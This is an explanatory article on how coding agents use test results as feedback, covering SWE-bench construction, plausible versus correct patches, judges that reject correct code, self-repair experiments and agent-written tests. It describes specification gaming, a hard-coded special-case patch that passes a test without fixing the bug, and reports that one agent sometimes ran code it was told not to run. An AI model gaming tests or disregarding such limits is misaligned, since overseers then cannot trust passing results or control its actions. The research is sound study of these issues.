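# Test Suites as Feedback for Coding Agents, and Reviewers That Reject Correct Code

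## What a passing test shows and who judges the patch

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands inside a software project. It produces a patch, which is a proposed change to the program's source code. Most projects have a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with expected ones. Programmers have long used test suites to notice when a change breaks something, and an agent can use them too. It runs the tests, reads the test results (pass or fail, error messages, printed output), revises the patch and runs the tests again. These test results are usually called execution feedback, and the whole cycle is called a self-correction loop.

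The loop moves the code only towards what the tests check. A suite can miss a fault or require a detail nobody asked for, and an agent can find a way to pass it without doing the task. A project can therefore add another judge after the tests, which may be a person or a reviewer model, a language model that reads the patch and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Reviewers also make mistakes, such as rejecting correct code. This matters most when a fixer, an agent that revises patches in response to review comments, acts on the rejection and changes code that worked.

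### From a bug report to a merged patch

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function `kernS` that turns a line of text into a formula. At one time it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints the bug report along with the test that came with the fix. Adapted to stand alone, the test takes three lines:

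```python
def test_kernS():
    x = Symbol("x")
    assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The last line runs the function on one input and compares the result with the formula on the right. If the two differ, or if the function crashes, the test fails. The formula is the test oracle, meaning whatever determines the right result. Here a developer wrote the oracle as an assertion, but an oracle can also be a reference program whose output counts as right, or a person who looks at the result.

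Suppose an agent gets this bug to fix. It starts with a copy of the code and the bug report (an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub). It finds `kernS`, edits it and runs the tests it can see, which are the project's existing tests and any written by a model ("generated tests"). The agent submits its patch when the results look good or its budget runs out.

In a benchmark, the evaluators wait until the agent submits its patch, then run held-out tests that the agent cannot see. A working project rarely has such tests for a new bug, because developers tend to write them together with the fix. Instead, the patch is judged by a reviewer model or by a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, who merges it into the main code or sends it back.

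### Plausible and correct

A patch is plausible if it passes a given test suite. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones, which make the program do everything it should on all the inputs it is meant to handle. A finite suite checks only some of those inputs. The test above, for example, tries one of the infinitely many lines of text that `kernS` accepts.

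Suppose two patches both pass the tests. One gives the variable its value at the right moment. The other adds a special case that returns the expected formula if the text is exactly `(2*x)/(x-1)`, so the program still crashes on any other text that triggers the bug. Writing the second patch is specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, which means satisfying the tests without doing what the task asked. A plausible patch can also be wrong by mistake, because its author overlooked a case that the tests don't cover.

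According to Wu and colleagues, whether passing tests show that a patch is correct depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected results are right, and the environment in which the tests run. Adding tests improves only the coverage, and even then a test can execute a changed line without checking what it produced. If a test's expected result is wrong, rerunning it repeats the error. As an example of a problem with the environment, they describe an older audit of repair systems in which the setup for the programming language PHP let the patched interpreter help determine whether its own tests passed.

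Test suites can also be too strict. The reference patch (many papers call it the "gold patch") is the fix that the project's developers adopted, but a correct patch need not resemble it. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in syntax from the developers' versions, and some changed a different place in the code. A test that follows the reference patch too closely will reject some of these. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a test that rejected a valid way of writing command-line options because it compared the list of options item by item.

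If an agent keeps revising a patch until a test passes, the pass was partly guaranteed, so it is weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on a test that had no influence on the patch. This is why some tests are held out. Held-out tests still may not be fully independent. A model that writes both the patch and the test can misread the issue in the same way in both, and a developer's test on a public website may have been in the model's training data.

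### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that turns past bug fixes into tasks. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (changes that contributors propose merging into a project) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor had written tests for the issue.

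They then ran each candidate's tests twice and recorded the results, first with only the pull request's tests added to the old code, then with the rest of the pull request added too. A fail-to-pass test is one that fails before the correct fix and passes after it. They dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install or run. After this step, 2,294 of the original 90,000 pull requests remained, about one in forty.

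The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the reference patch changes about 33. After the agent submits its patch, the evaluators apply it and run the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the problem is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and check whether the patch broke something else. A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

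A median of 51 tests per task check existing behaviour, but only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the other 60%, whether a patch counts as solving the issue depends on a single test, although that test can contain several comparisons. The way the tasks were built shows only that this test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, not how it will treat an agent's patch, which is a third version of the code.

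SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators put together in 2024, after finding tasks in which the tests rejected correct solutions or the issue was too vague to act on. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how underspecified the issue was and how much the fail-to-pass tests would exclude valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three developers gave it a 2 or higher on either scale.

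Both scales measure unfairness to the agent. Annotators could report tests that are too easy to pass only in a free-text field for other problems. The `kernS` test got the best possible rating, with the comment that it covers all possible solutions, yet the special-case patch described above would pass it. "Verified" is therefore a better guarantee that the tests accept good patches than that they reject bad ones.

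The research organisation Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Other groups have since extended the idea to more programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

### A guard that let the integer 1 through

One SWE-bench task shows how a patch can look finished without doing what was asked. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its `__isnull` lookup selects database records by whether a field is empty. A programmer writes `alias__isnull=True` for records without an alias and `alias__isnull=False` for the rest. Django also accepted other values that Python treats as true or false. Ericson reported in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value* that such values worked in simple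 queries but silently went wrong in some queries that join several tables. The ticket's description proposes that Django raise an error for these values.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave this task to an agent running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with a budget of twelve turns. The agent found the right place and added a guard, in which `self.rhs` is the value the programmer passed:

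```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

This reads almost word for word like the request. But `in` compares by equality, and Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and 0 as equal to `False`. So `1 in (True, False)` is true, and the guard still accepts 1 without raising its error. A text value such as `'false'` does trigger the error, but a Django maintainer on the ticket expected a lot of people to be using 1 and 0. His own sketch of a fix tested the type instead, with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which rejects 1.

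The patch included a test that passes in the value 1 and expects an error. This test would have failed on the agent's own guard and exposed the mistake, but it never ran. The agent's environment blocked the first attempt because of how the command gave the file's path, and on the second, the test runner pytest found no tests. The agent used its last turn to finish. Anyone reading the patch would see a clear guard in the right file and a new test for the right behaviour. A small reviewer model that saw only the issue and the patch accepted it in all five votes. The official fail-to-pass test failed, and Guo and colleagues recorded the patch as wrong because of an omission.

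The official test is also flawed, because a guard that correctly raised an error for 1, as requested in the ticket's description, would fail it. While discussing the ticket, the maintainers decided to start with a deprecation warning and add the error only in a later version. In Debian's *tests.py*, a copy of the test file from Django 3.2, the test passes the value 1 and checks for the exact wording of that warning.

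### Two kinds of mistake

Test suites, reviewer models and human reviewers can all be treated as judges that accept or reject a patch. Set against the truth about the patch, each verdict lands in one of four cells, and the letters stand for the number of patches in each:

| | Patch is correct | Patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | right acceptance (a) | false acceptance (b) |
| **Judge rejects** | false rejection (c) | catch (d) |

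Three rates follow from the counts:

- false acceptance rate = b / (b + d), the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts
- false rejection rate = c / (a + c), the share of correct patches that the judge rejects
- catch rate = d / (b + d), the share of wrong patches that the judge rejects

If a judge always accepts or rejects, its catch rate and false acceptance rate add up to 1. Guo and colleagues let their reviewers answer "uncertain" and keep those cases in the denominators, so a reviewer that often abstains can have low values for both rates.

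A catch rate means little on its own, because a judge that rejects every submission will catch all the wrong ones. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In Guo and colleagues' main set, 101 of 154 submissions were wrong, so a judge that rejected them all would have been right 66% of the time.

The false rejection rate is also easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are mistaken, c / (c + d), which depends on what share of the patches are correct. For example, a hypothetical judge might catch 80% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones. If 30 of 100 patches are correct, it rejects 6 correct patches and 56 wrong ones, so about one rejection in ten is a mistake. If 90 of the 100 are correct, it rejects 18 correct patches and 8 wrong ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. As coding agents improve, a growing share of the same judge's rejections will be mistaken.

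Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. When a judge is looking for defects, a false positive is a false alarm about something sound, and OpenAI uses the term this way for good tasks that its screening threw out. When a positive means a pass, a false positive is a wrong patch that the judge accepted. The meaning of "false negative" reverses too, and some papers call the rejection of correct code "over-rejection". Here, "false acceptance" means that a judge accepted wrong code and "false rejection" means that it rejected correct code, whatever term the source used.

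Experiments mostly use the official tests to decide whether a patch is correct, but those tests can be wrong. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes another Django task, to deprecate a template filter named `length_is`, where the test checks for a warning whose exact wording the task doesn't specify. A patch that gives the right kind of warning in different words fails that test. If a reviewer model correctly accepts the patch, an experiment that treats the official tests as the truth will record a false acceptance.

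## How an agent uses a failing test to correct its code

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns a person's initials, and an agent writes this:

```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split())
```

The agent runs the project's tests. One of them calls the function and compares the result with an expected string:

```python
self.assertEqual(initials("Ada Lovelace"), "A.L.")
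```

The function returns `AL`, so the test fails and Python prints a message:

```
AssertionError: 'AL' != 'A.L.'
```

The software around the model adds this output to the text the model reads next. The model can now infer that this project puts a full stop after each letter, and revise the code to match. The agent runs the tests again, they pass, and it submits the patch.

This repair was easy because the message contained a requirement that the task had left out. But the developers might have put their formatting rule in a helper function and tested it like this:

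```python
self.assertTrue(follows_house_style(initials("Ada Lovelace")))
```

The message is now `AssertionError: False is not true`. The agent knows that its output is wrong, but not whether the project requires full stops, spaces or lower-case letters. If it has access to the repository, it can open `follows_house_style` and read the rule. In many experiments on self-repair, the model gets only the task, its own code and the error message, so it would have to guess.

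### Diagnosing the failure and deciding when to stop

Models repair some kinds of errors more often than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models short Python problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. When a program failed, the model was given its code and the error message and tried again, up to four times. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that first failed on an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the missing name, but after a wrong answer the model has to work out which step of its reasoning failed. Differences between the problems may also explain part of the gap. A model can leave a name undefined even when it has understood the problem, whereas a wrong answer often means that it misunderstood.

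Writing out a diagnosis before changing the code seems to help the model. Arimbur compared a bare request for a fix with a prompt that asked what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. Over two rounds of revision, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 percentage points with the longer prompt and 6.7 with the bare one. These were separate runs, and the model's score on the first attempt, which the repair prompt cannot affect, varied between 81% and 84%, so some of the difference in gains is probably noise.

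The loop also needs a stopping rule, because a model can keep revising without reaching a correct program. Arimbur's loop stopped when all the tests passed or after five attempts in total. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick used all five, producing a wrong answer, then an undefined name, then two more wrong answers, then a program that ran out of time. The first two revisions produced 76–95% of the total gain, but later ones sometimes helped. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem on its fourth attempt, after three wrong answers.

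Agents that work in a whole repository decide for themselves which tests to run and when the patch is ready. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 traces (complete logs of an agent's work on a task) that developers had submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard. The traces cover four agents running on twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, ranging from 2.0 for Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

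On average, 57.9% of these runs passed, and late runs passed more often than early ones. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 42% in the first third of the conversation to 72% in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents understand the problem better as they work. The rate would rise somewhat even without better understanding, because agents often start by reproducing the bug with a test that should fail, and they tend to stop once their tests pass.

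### Why another attempt can look like learning

When an agent's code passes after earlier failures, the model may have used information in the failure message. It may also have made a fresh attempt that happened to work, because language models generate text partly at random and can write a different program each time. In either case, the tests separated the successful program from the failed ones.

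A self-correction loop can raise a model's success rate through fresh attempts and selection alone, even if the model makes no use of the error messages. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 30% of independent attempts. With five attempts and tests that reliably identify a correct program, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Without the tests, submitting one of the five programs at random would succeed 30% of the time.

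Small models can't easily do this selection themselves. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports from earlier work that a small model choosing among its own programs did no better than random choice. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) looked at 26 ways of selecting, checking or repairing programs after small models had written them. None beat the usual baseline of generating several programs and keeping the best.

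To find out whether the information helps, an experiment has to compare repair with independent attempts ("resampling") using equal compute. A repair usually takes more compute than a fresh attempt because the model also has to read the failed program and the error output. If one repair takes as much compute as two fresh attempts in the example above, it must succeed more than 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time to be the better choice. In general, if a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a repair takes as much compute as *c* fresh attempts, the repair must succeed with probability above 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶜ.

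This threshold is much lower on hard tasks. If a fresh attempt works only 1% of the time, a repair that takes twice as much compute needs to succeed only about 2% of the time. So even a slightly informative message could make repair worthwhile on tasks the model has already failed several times, and people are most likely to use repair on those tasks.

### Early results and what has changed since

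The first papers on self-repair reported encouraging results. Self-Debug, by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, prompted models with error messages, test traces or explanations of their own code, and reported that the models could find and fix their bugs. Reflexion, from 2023, had an agent write down lessons from a failed attempt and use them in the next one.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse. Researchers seem to have accepted this finding. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for refining a model's output relies on an outside signal, such as running the code. Self-critique without such a signal has become rare, although one analysis they cite finds that it still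 has some value when the model rechecks explicit constraints.

Olausson and colleagues, also in 2024, questioned how well self-repair works even when the model has test results. According to Arimbur, they found that GPT-4 benefited substantially, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. İşcan cites the same paper for the finding that generating extra independent samples worked better than repair once the compute used for feedback was counted.

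Arimbur argues that this has changed with newer models. All seven models in that experiment improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, and even the 8-billion-parameter model gained without any special training. However, Arimbur counted a problem as solved from its first pass onwards, so a model's score could not fall. The tests that produced the error messages also decided the score, so the gains are in programs that pass those tests, some of which may be wrong. Some of the gain also had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most on HumanEval, but its initial score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the script that extracted the code.

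The comparison with resampling is more informative. Arimbur gave four of the models either a first attempt and up to four repairs, or five independent attempts, on HumanEval's 164 problems:

| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with five samples | Tokens | Estimated tokens if sampling stopped at the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195K | 79.9% | 219K | up to 101K |
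| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112K | 90.9% | 231K | up to 78K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155K | 86.0% | 255K | up to 101K |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102K | 92.7% | 223K | up to 66K |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, determine most of the cost. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the sampling method drew five programs for every problem, even when the first one solved it. Arimbur concludes that repair is always more token-efficient, based on reported totals that don't adjust for this difference. The last column estimates how many tokens sampling would have used with the same stopping rule.

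Qwen3 32B solved 144 of the 164 problems on its first attempt in the repair loop. If sampling began with the same success rate, four more samples for each of the other 20 problems would bring the total to at most 244. At the reported average of about 272 tokens per sample, sampling would use at most about 66,000 tokens, well below the 102,000 that repair used. By this estimate, sampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

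Two of the larger models still solved more problems with repair than with five samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more and Scout solved six more. Useful information in the error messages could explain this, but so could the way the models chose tokens, since repair always used the most likely next token and sampling was more random.

### Feedback against a placebo

İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* tests the value of the information more directly. The experiment used three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and short Python problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Each of its 290 cases paired a model with a problem on which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed the visible tests. By the calculation above, feedback should be most likely to help in hard cases like these.

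For each case, the model made four new attempts under each of five conditions. One condition was a placebo that replaced the real test failures with generic advice about requirements, using the same layout and number of bullet points. A case counted as solved only if one of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a second set that never appeared in a prompt.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved (of 290) |
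|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six real test failures | 26 |
| Up to six real test failures, without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and placebo bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

Models did worst when they saw their own failed program but nothing about why it failed. Fresh attempts solved 25 cases that models shown only the failed program did not, while the reverse was true of 7 cases. İşcan could not separate the effect of the failed code from that of a longer prompt. In a further run, the only addition to the fresh-attempt prompt was an instruction to write a corrected solution, and it had no clear effect.

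Real test failures helped when the program was already in the prompt. Models solved 26 cases with them and 11 with the placebo. But this only brought the models back to where they would have been with a fresh attempt, and the prompts were longer, averaging 1,483 characters compared with 406 for fresh attempts. İşcan equalised the number of programs each condition produced but not the amount of text in the prompts. If both had been equal, the fresh attempts would probably have solved more cases.

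The feedback did help models solve cases in fewer attempts. With the program and the real failures in the prompt, models solved 17 of their 26 cases in the first two attempts, compared with 8 of 26 for fresh attempts. A team limited to two attempts might therefore prefer the feedback, although İşcan reports these counts only descriptively and did not test the difference.

The evidence that the content of the feedback matters is also somewhat fragile. Real feedback had a statistically significant advantage over the placebo in the main sample, but the placebo did better in a separate sample of 60 cases. İşcan later ran five follow-up experiments, and the two that gave the models the most informative content showed no advantage over a placebo. Chen and colleagues cite the study to support the idea that feedback is valuable because a failing test is a counterexample to the program. The comparison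 with the placebo fits that idea, but they do not mention that fresh attempts did just as well.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) found that repairing only the most suspicious piece of a program did worse than rewriting the whole program from scratch, except on budgets below the 372 tokens that one fresh attempt uses. The method ranks pieces of code by how strongly running them correlates with failing tests, and the model then rewrites the top-ranked piece. This beat rewriting a random piece of the same length by 3.2 percentage points, less than the five that the study's decision rule required.

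### Repairing real projects without running the tests

These experiments have little in common with how a large model fixes a bug in a real project, where an agent can read thousands of lines of code, write its own script to reproduce the bug and choose which tests to run. Lin and colleagues studied this case in 3,000 controlled repair attempts, using the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

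Each agent attempted each task under four kinds of rule, one of which came in two versions:

- **Prohibited:** The prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the packages that the project depends on were missing. The agent could still read files and run simple Python commands.
- **Quota:** The agent had a budget of one or three points. A test run cost one point and a script 0.3.
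- **Budget-guided:** The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to consider whether each run was worth the cost.
- **Unrestricted:** The agent could run whatever it liked.

The table adds up the tasks solved in the two benchmarks and averages the cost per task:

| Rule | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 127 of 200; 66K tokens; 9 min | 147 of 200; 474K tokens; 11 min | 20 of 200; 153K tokens; 8 min |
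| Quota, one point | 125; 115K; 14 min | 140; 393K; 11 min | 31; 351K; 16 min |
| Quota, three points | 127; 133K; 15 min | 142; 552K; 11 min | 18; 351K; 18 min |
| Budget-guided | 130; 139K; 16 min | 142; 495K; 11 min | 22; 420K; 18 min |
| Unrestricted | 131; 163K; 19 min | 148; 509K; 11 min | 20; 302K; 19 min |

Being able to run the tests made very little difference to the number of tasks solved. For the two commercial agents, the average gain was 1.25 percentage points, and no difference between runs that prohibited execution and runs that left it unrestricted was statistically significant. Across all three agents, execution turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. With execution, Claude Code used about two and a half times as many tokens and took about twice as long, while Codex's token use and time hardly changed.

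These results are consistent with execution having a real benefit of a few percentage points. Only one of the six comparisons (Codex on Verified) was precise enough to establish that the difference was smaller than five points. Claude Code also sometimes ran code when told not to, and got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times per task. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated its Verified tasks with the test commands blocked, and it solved 63, compared with 67 in the unrestricted runs. Among the Verified tasks on which it had obeyed the prompt, the gap was 4.8 points.

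The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, which would make running the tests less necessary. Lin and colleagues point out that the patches written with and without execution usually differed, so the agents were not simply repeating a remembered fix. They also argue that Qwen2.5-Coder finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, but this is weak reassurance because Verified is a selection from tasks that had been public since 2023. Having seen a project's later code can also help a model even if it doesn't copy a patch word for word.

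The quota results are harder to interpret because the agents did not keep to their quotas. OpenCode solved the most tasks with a quota of one point, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the limit kept it focused on editing. But on the Lite tasks it launched 12.9 test runs per task under that quota, more than the 10.7 it launched with no limit. The two conditions differed more clearly in how often it submitted a non-empty patch, which it did on 74 of the 100 Lite tasks under the one-point quota and on only 50 when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues think that test output was using up the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

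### Why the feedback changed so few results

The commercial agents rarely needed a test to find the right file. On tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the files in the reference patch about 98% of the time in both settings. It often ran code before its first edit, but only 80 of the 164 runs gave it a clue about where the bug was. The rest ended in environment errors or printed nothing useful.

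The commercial agents also edited their code only once in 54% to 66% of attempts, depending on the agent and the rule, rather than correcting it repeatedly. In unrestricted runs, Claude Code changed its code after a test run on 67.5% of tasks and Codex on 31%. For many bugs, the model wrote a correct patch from reading the code, and the test run only confirmed it.

The data don't show that feedback matters more for complicated bugs. On the 13 Verified tasks whose reference patch changed at least four separate places, Claude Code solved six (46%) without execution and three (23%) with it. With so few tasks, this is poor evidence that execution hurts. Lin and colleagues studied only bug fixes, and they note that execution may help more with tasks such as improving performance, where the agent needs to measure how the program behaves.

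Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that they classed as failures both with and without execution, and examined the checks each agent ran after its first edit in the unrestricted runs. Claude Code ran its own checks on 80 of these tasks, and at least one check passed on 65 of them (81.2%), even though the patch failed the official tests. Codex ran its own checks on 52 of the tasks, and at least one passed on all 52.

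The group of tasks behind the 81.2% is probably larger than its label implies. The paper reports 58 tasks that Claude Code failed both ways, but the 80 come from a group of 84. Claude Code failed 84 tasks at least one way, so the group may include 26 that it solved only one way. Even if all 26 were among the 65 with a passing check, the other 39 would be consistent failures, about two thirds of the 58.

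A passing check is also weak evidence that a patch is correct, since it could be an existing test unrelated to the bug or a script that finished without crashing. Still, in most of these failures, Claude Code and Codex had at least one result suggesting that their patch worked. OpenCode, by contrast, ran a check on only 90 of its 172 consistently failed tasks, and a check passed on only 10. Better use of error messages might help OpenCode, but Claude Code and Codex would first need a check that fails on the wrong patch, and for a new bug they often have to write that test themselves.

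## Tests that the agent writes for itself

A new bug rarely comes with a test that fails on the broken code, so an agent that needs one has to write it from the issue text.

The agent writes its tests and its patch from the same text, so a single misreading can end up in both. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may change how the function handles non-empty lists and then test it on a non-empty list. The test passes, but the bug is still there. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it is likely to overlook the empty list in those too.

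Running the test on the old code first would expose this mistake. The function always worked on ordinary lists, so the test would pass both before and after the fix. But this doesn't help if the test fails on the old code for the wrong reason. Suppose an issue asks for a warning and the agent takes it to mean an error. Its test for the error fails on the old code and passes on its own patch, even though both the test and the patch are wrong.

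### What agents put in their tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents write tests and whether doing so helps them. It analyses 3,000 public runs, in which six models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through a command line. The agent's prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

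The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while MiniMax M2 wrote them on 98.6% and solved 61.0%. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that tests are useless. The count includes only new Python files with typical test names, which excludes existing tests and quick checks run directly from the command line.

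Most of what the agents wrote in these files displayed values and did not check them. Across the five models that wrote enough files to analyse, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 print statements that showed a value from the running program, and 8,796 assertions. The difference looks like this:

```python
print(result)
assert result == expected
```

A print statement only shows a result, and the agent has to decide whether it is right. Unless something crashes, a file that contains only print statements will finish without an error even if every value is wrong. More than half of the assertions the agents wrote required one exact value, which the agents usually had to work out from their own reading of the issue.

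Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models and reran the 500 tasks. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told the other two models, which had written tests on most tasks, not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it changed its habit | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
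| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 466 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 184 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 340 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 373 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with each prompt, but 27 of the tasks it solved with the new prompt were ones it had failed with the old one. Running the old prompt twice might produce a similar difference, but each prompt ran only once per task. The additional tests also raised GPT-5.2's output tokens by about 20%.

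It is less clear that models can stop writing tests without solving fewer tasks. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved slightly fewer, and the confidence intervals include losses of up to 6.4 and 5.8 percentage points, respectively. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek actually stopped writing tests, the number it solved fell from 236 to 215, though gains on other tasks partly offset this. That drop probably overstates the harm, because DeepSeek had written tests more often on tasks that it solved. The 373 tasks therefore include a disproportionate number of first-run successes, some of which would have become failures on any second run. Some of the public runs also used an older version of mini-SWE-agent.

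These results resemble those of Lin and colleagues, who found that letting strong agents run code made little difference to how many bugs they fixed. In both cases, a small benefit could have gone undetected. There is much stronger evidence that writing fewer tests saves tokens, at least for Kimi and DeepSeek.

### Revising a patch until it passes a generated test

A generated test has more influence when an agent must keep revising its patch until the test passes. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues studied this in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system, Agentless, wrote a patch and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue.

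With Claude, 50 of the 229 patches that passed their generated tests (21.8%) failed the held-out official tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Ahmed and colleagues call this test overfitting, whether the patch is too narrow, the test is too weak, or both.

They then tried to improve the patches that had failed their generated tests. In each round, the model read the test's output on the old and new code, and chose whether to change the patch or the test. The loop kept a new version only if that version scored higher on three equally weighted criteria: whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how many of the changed lines it ran. The loop ended when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds.

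| Model | Patches | Pass the generated test | Also pass the official tests | Fail the official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Change | +22 | +8 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | Change | +22 | +9 | +13 |

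Refinement raised the share of Claude's passing patches that were wrong only slightly, from 21.8% to 25.5%. But only 8 of the 22 passing patches it added were right (36%), compared with 78% of those that passed before refinement. Some of this drop is expected, because refinement ran only on tasks where the first patch had failed its test, and these are probably harder.

Refinement rarely damaged working code. Only two of Claude's tasks went from solved to unsolved, so at least 12 of the 14 wrong patches had been wrong before refinement. But they now passed a test, and anyone relying on that test would have accepted them. The benefit was also smaller than the eight right patches in the table. One of those had already passed the official tests before refinement, and two solved tasks were lost, so Claude had a net gain of five solved tasks out of 449.

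A bug in Django's administration pages shows how a patch can fit a test too closely. Django displayed stored data in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only this example from the issue. Claude's first patch failed it, so the loop produced a second patch, which converted the value to JSON and displayed the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion failed. This patch passed the generated test. But the official test included a value that can't be converted to JSON, and required the page to show that value unchanged. The second patch would have made the field look empty.

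Showing Claude less of the test did not solve the problem. In one version of the experiment, Claude received only a pass or fail result for its patch and produced 14 newly passing patches, of which 6 were right and 8 wrong. Claude also seems to have relied too heavily on the tests. In 18 of the 22 successful refinements with the test visible, it changed only the code, although the test could equally have been wrong.

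### Reproducing a bug and recognising a fix

Researchers usually judge a generated test by whether it reproduces the bug, meaning that it fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. *SWT-Bench* (2024) scores tests this way. It also used generated tests to filter patches, keeping only those that made a previously failing test pass. This doubled the agents' precision, the share of kept patches that are correct.

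Wu and colleagues report that the filter's precision reached 47.8%, but its recall, the share of correct patches it kept, was only 20%, which means a false rejection rate of 80%. If that precision was double the unfiltered rate, about 24 in every 100 patches were correct before filtering. Of those 100, the filter would keep about 5 correct patches and 5 wrong ones, and discard 19 correct patches and 71 wrong ones. This might be acceptable for an agent with many patches to choose from, but an agent with only one correct patch would probably lose it.

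Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the tests they write still often reject correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. They sorted the patches by whether they passed the official tests, which gave an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. They then asked coding agents to write tests for each task and ran these tests on every patch.

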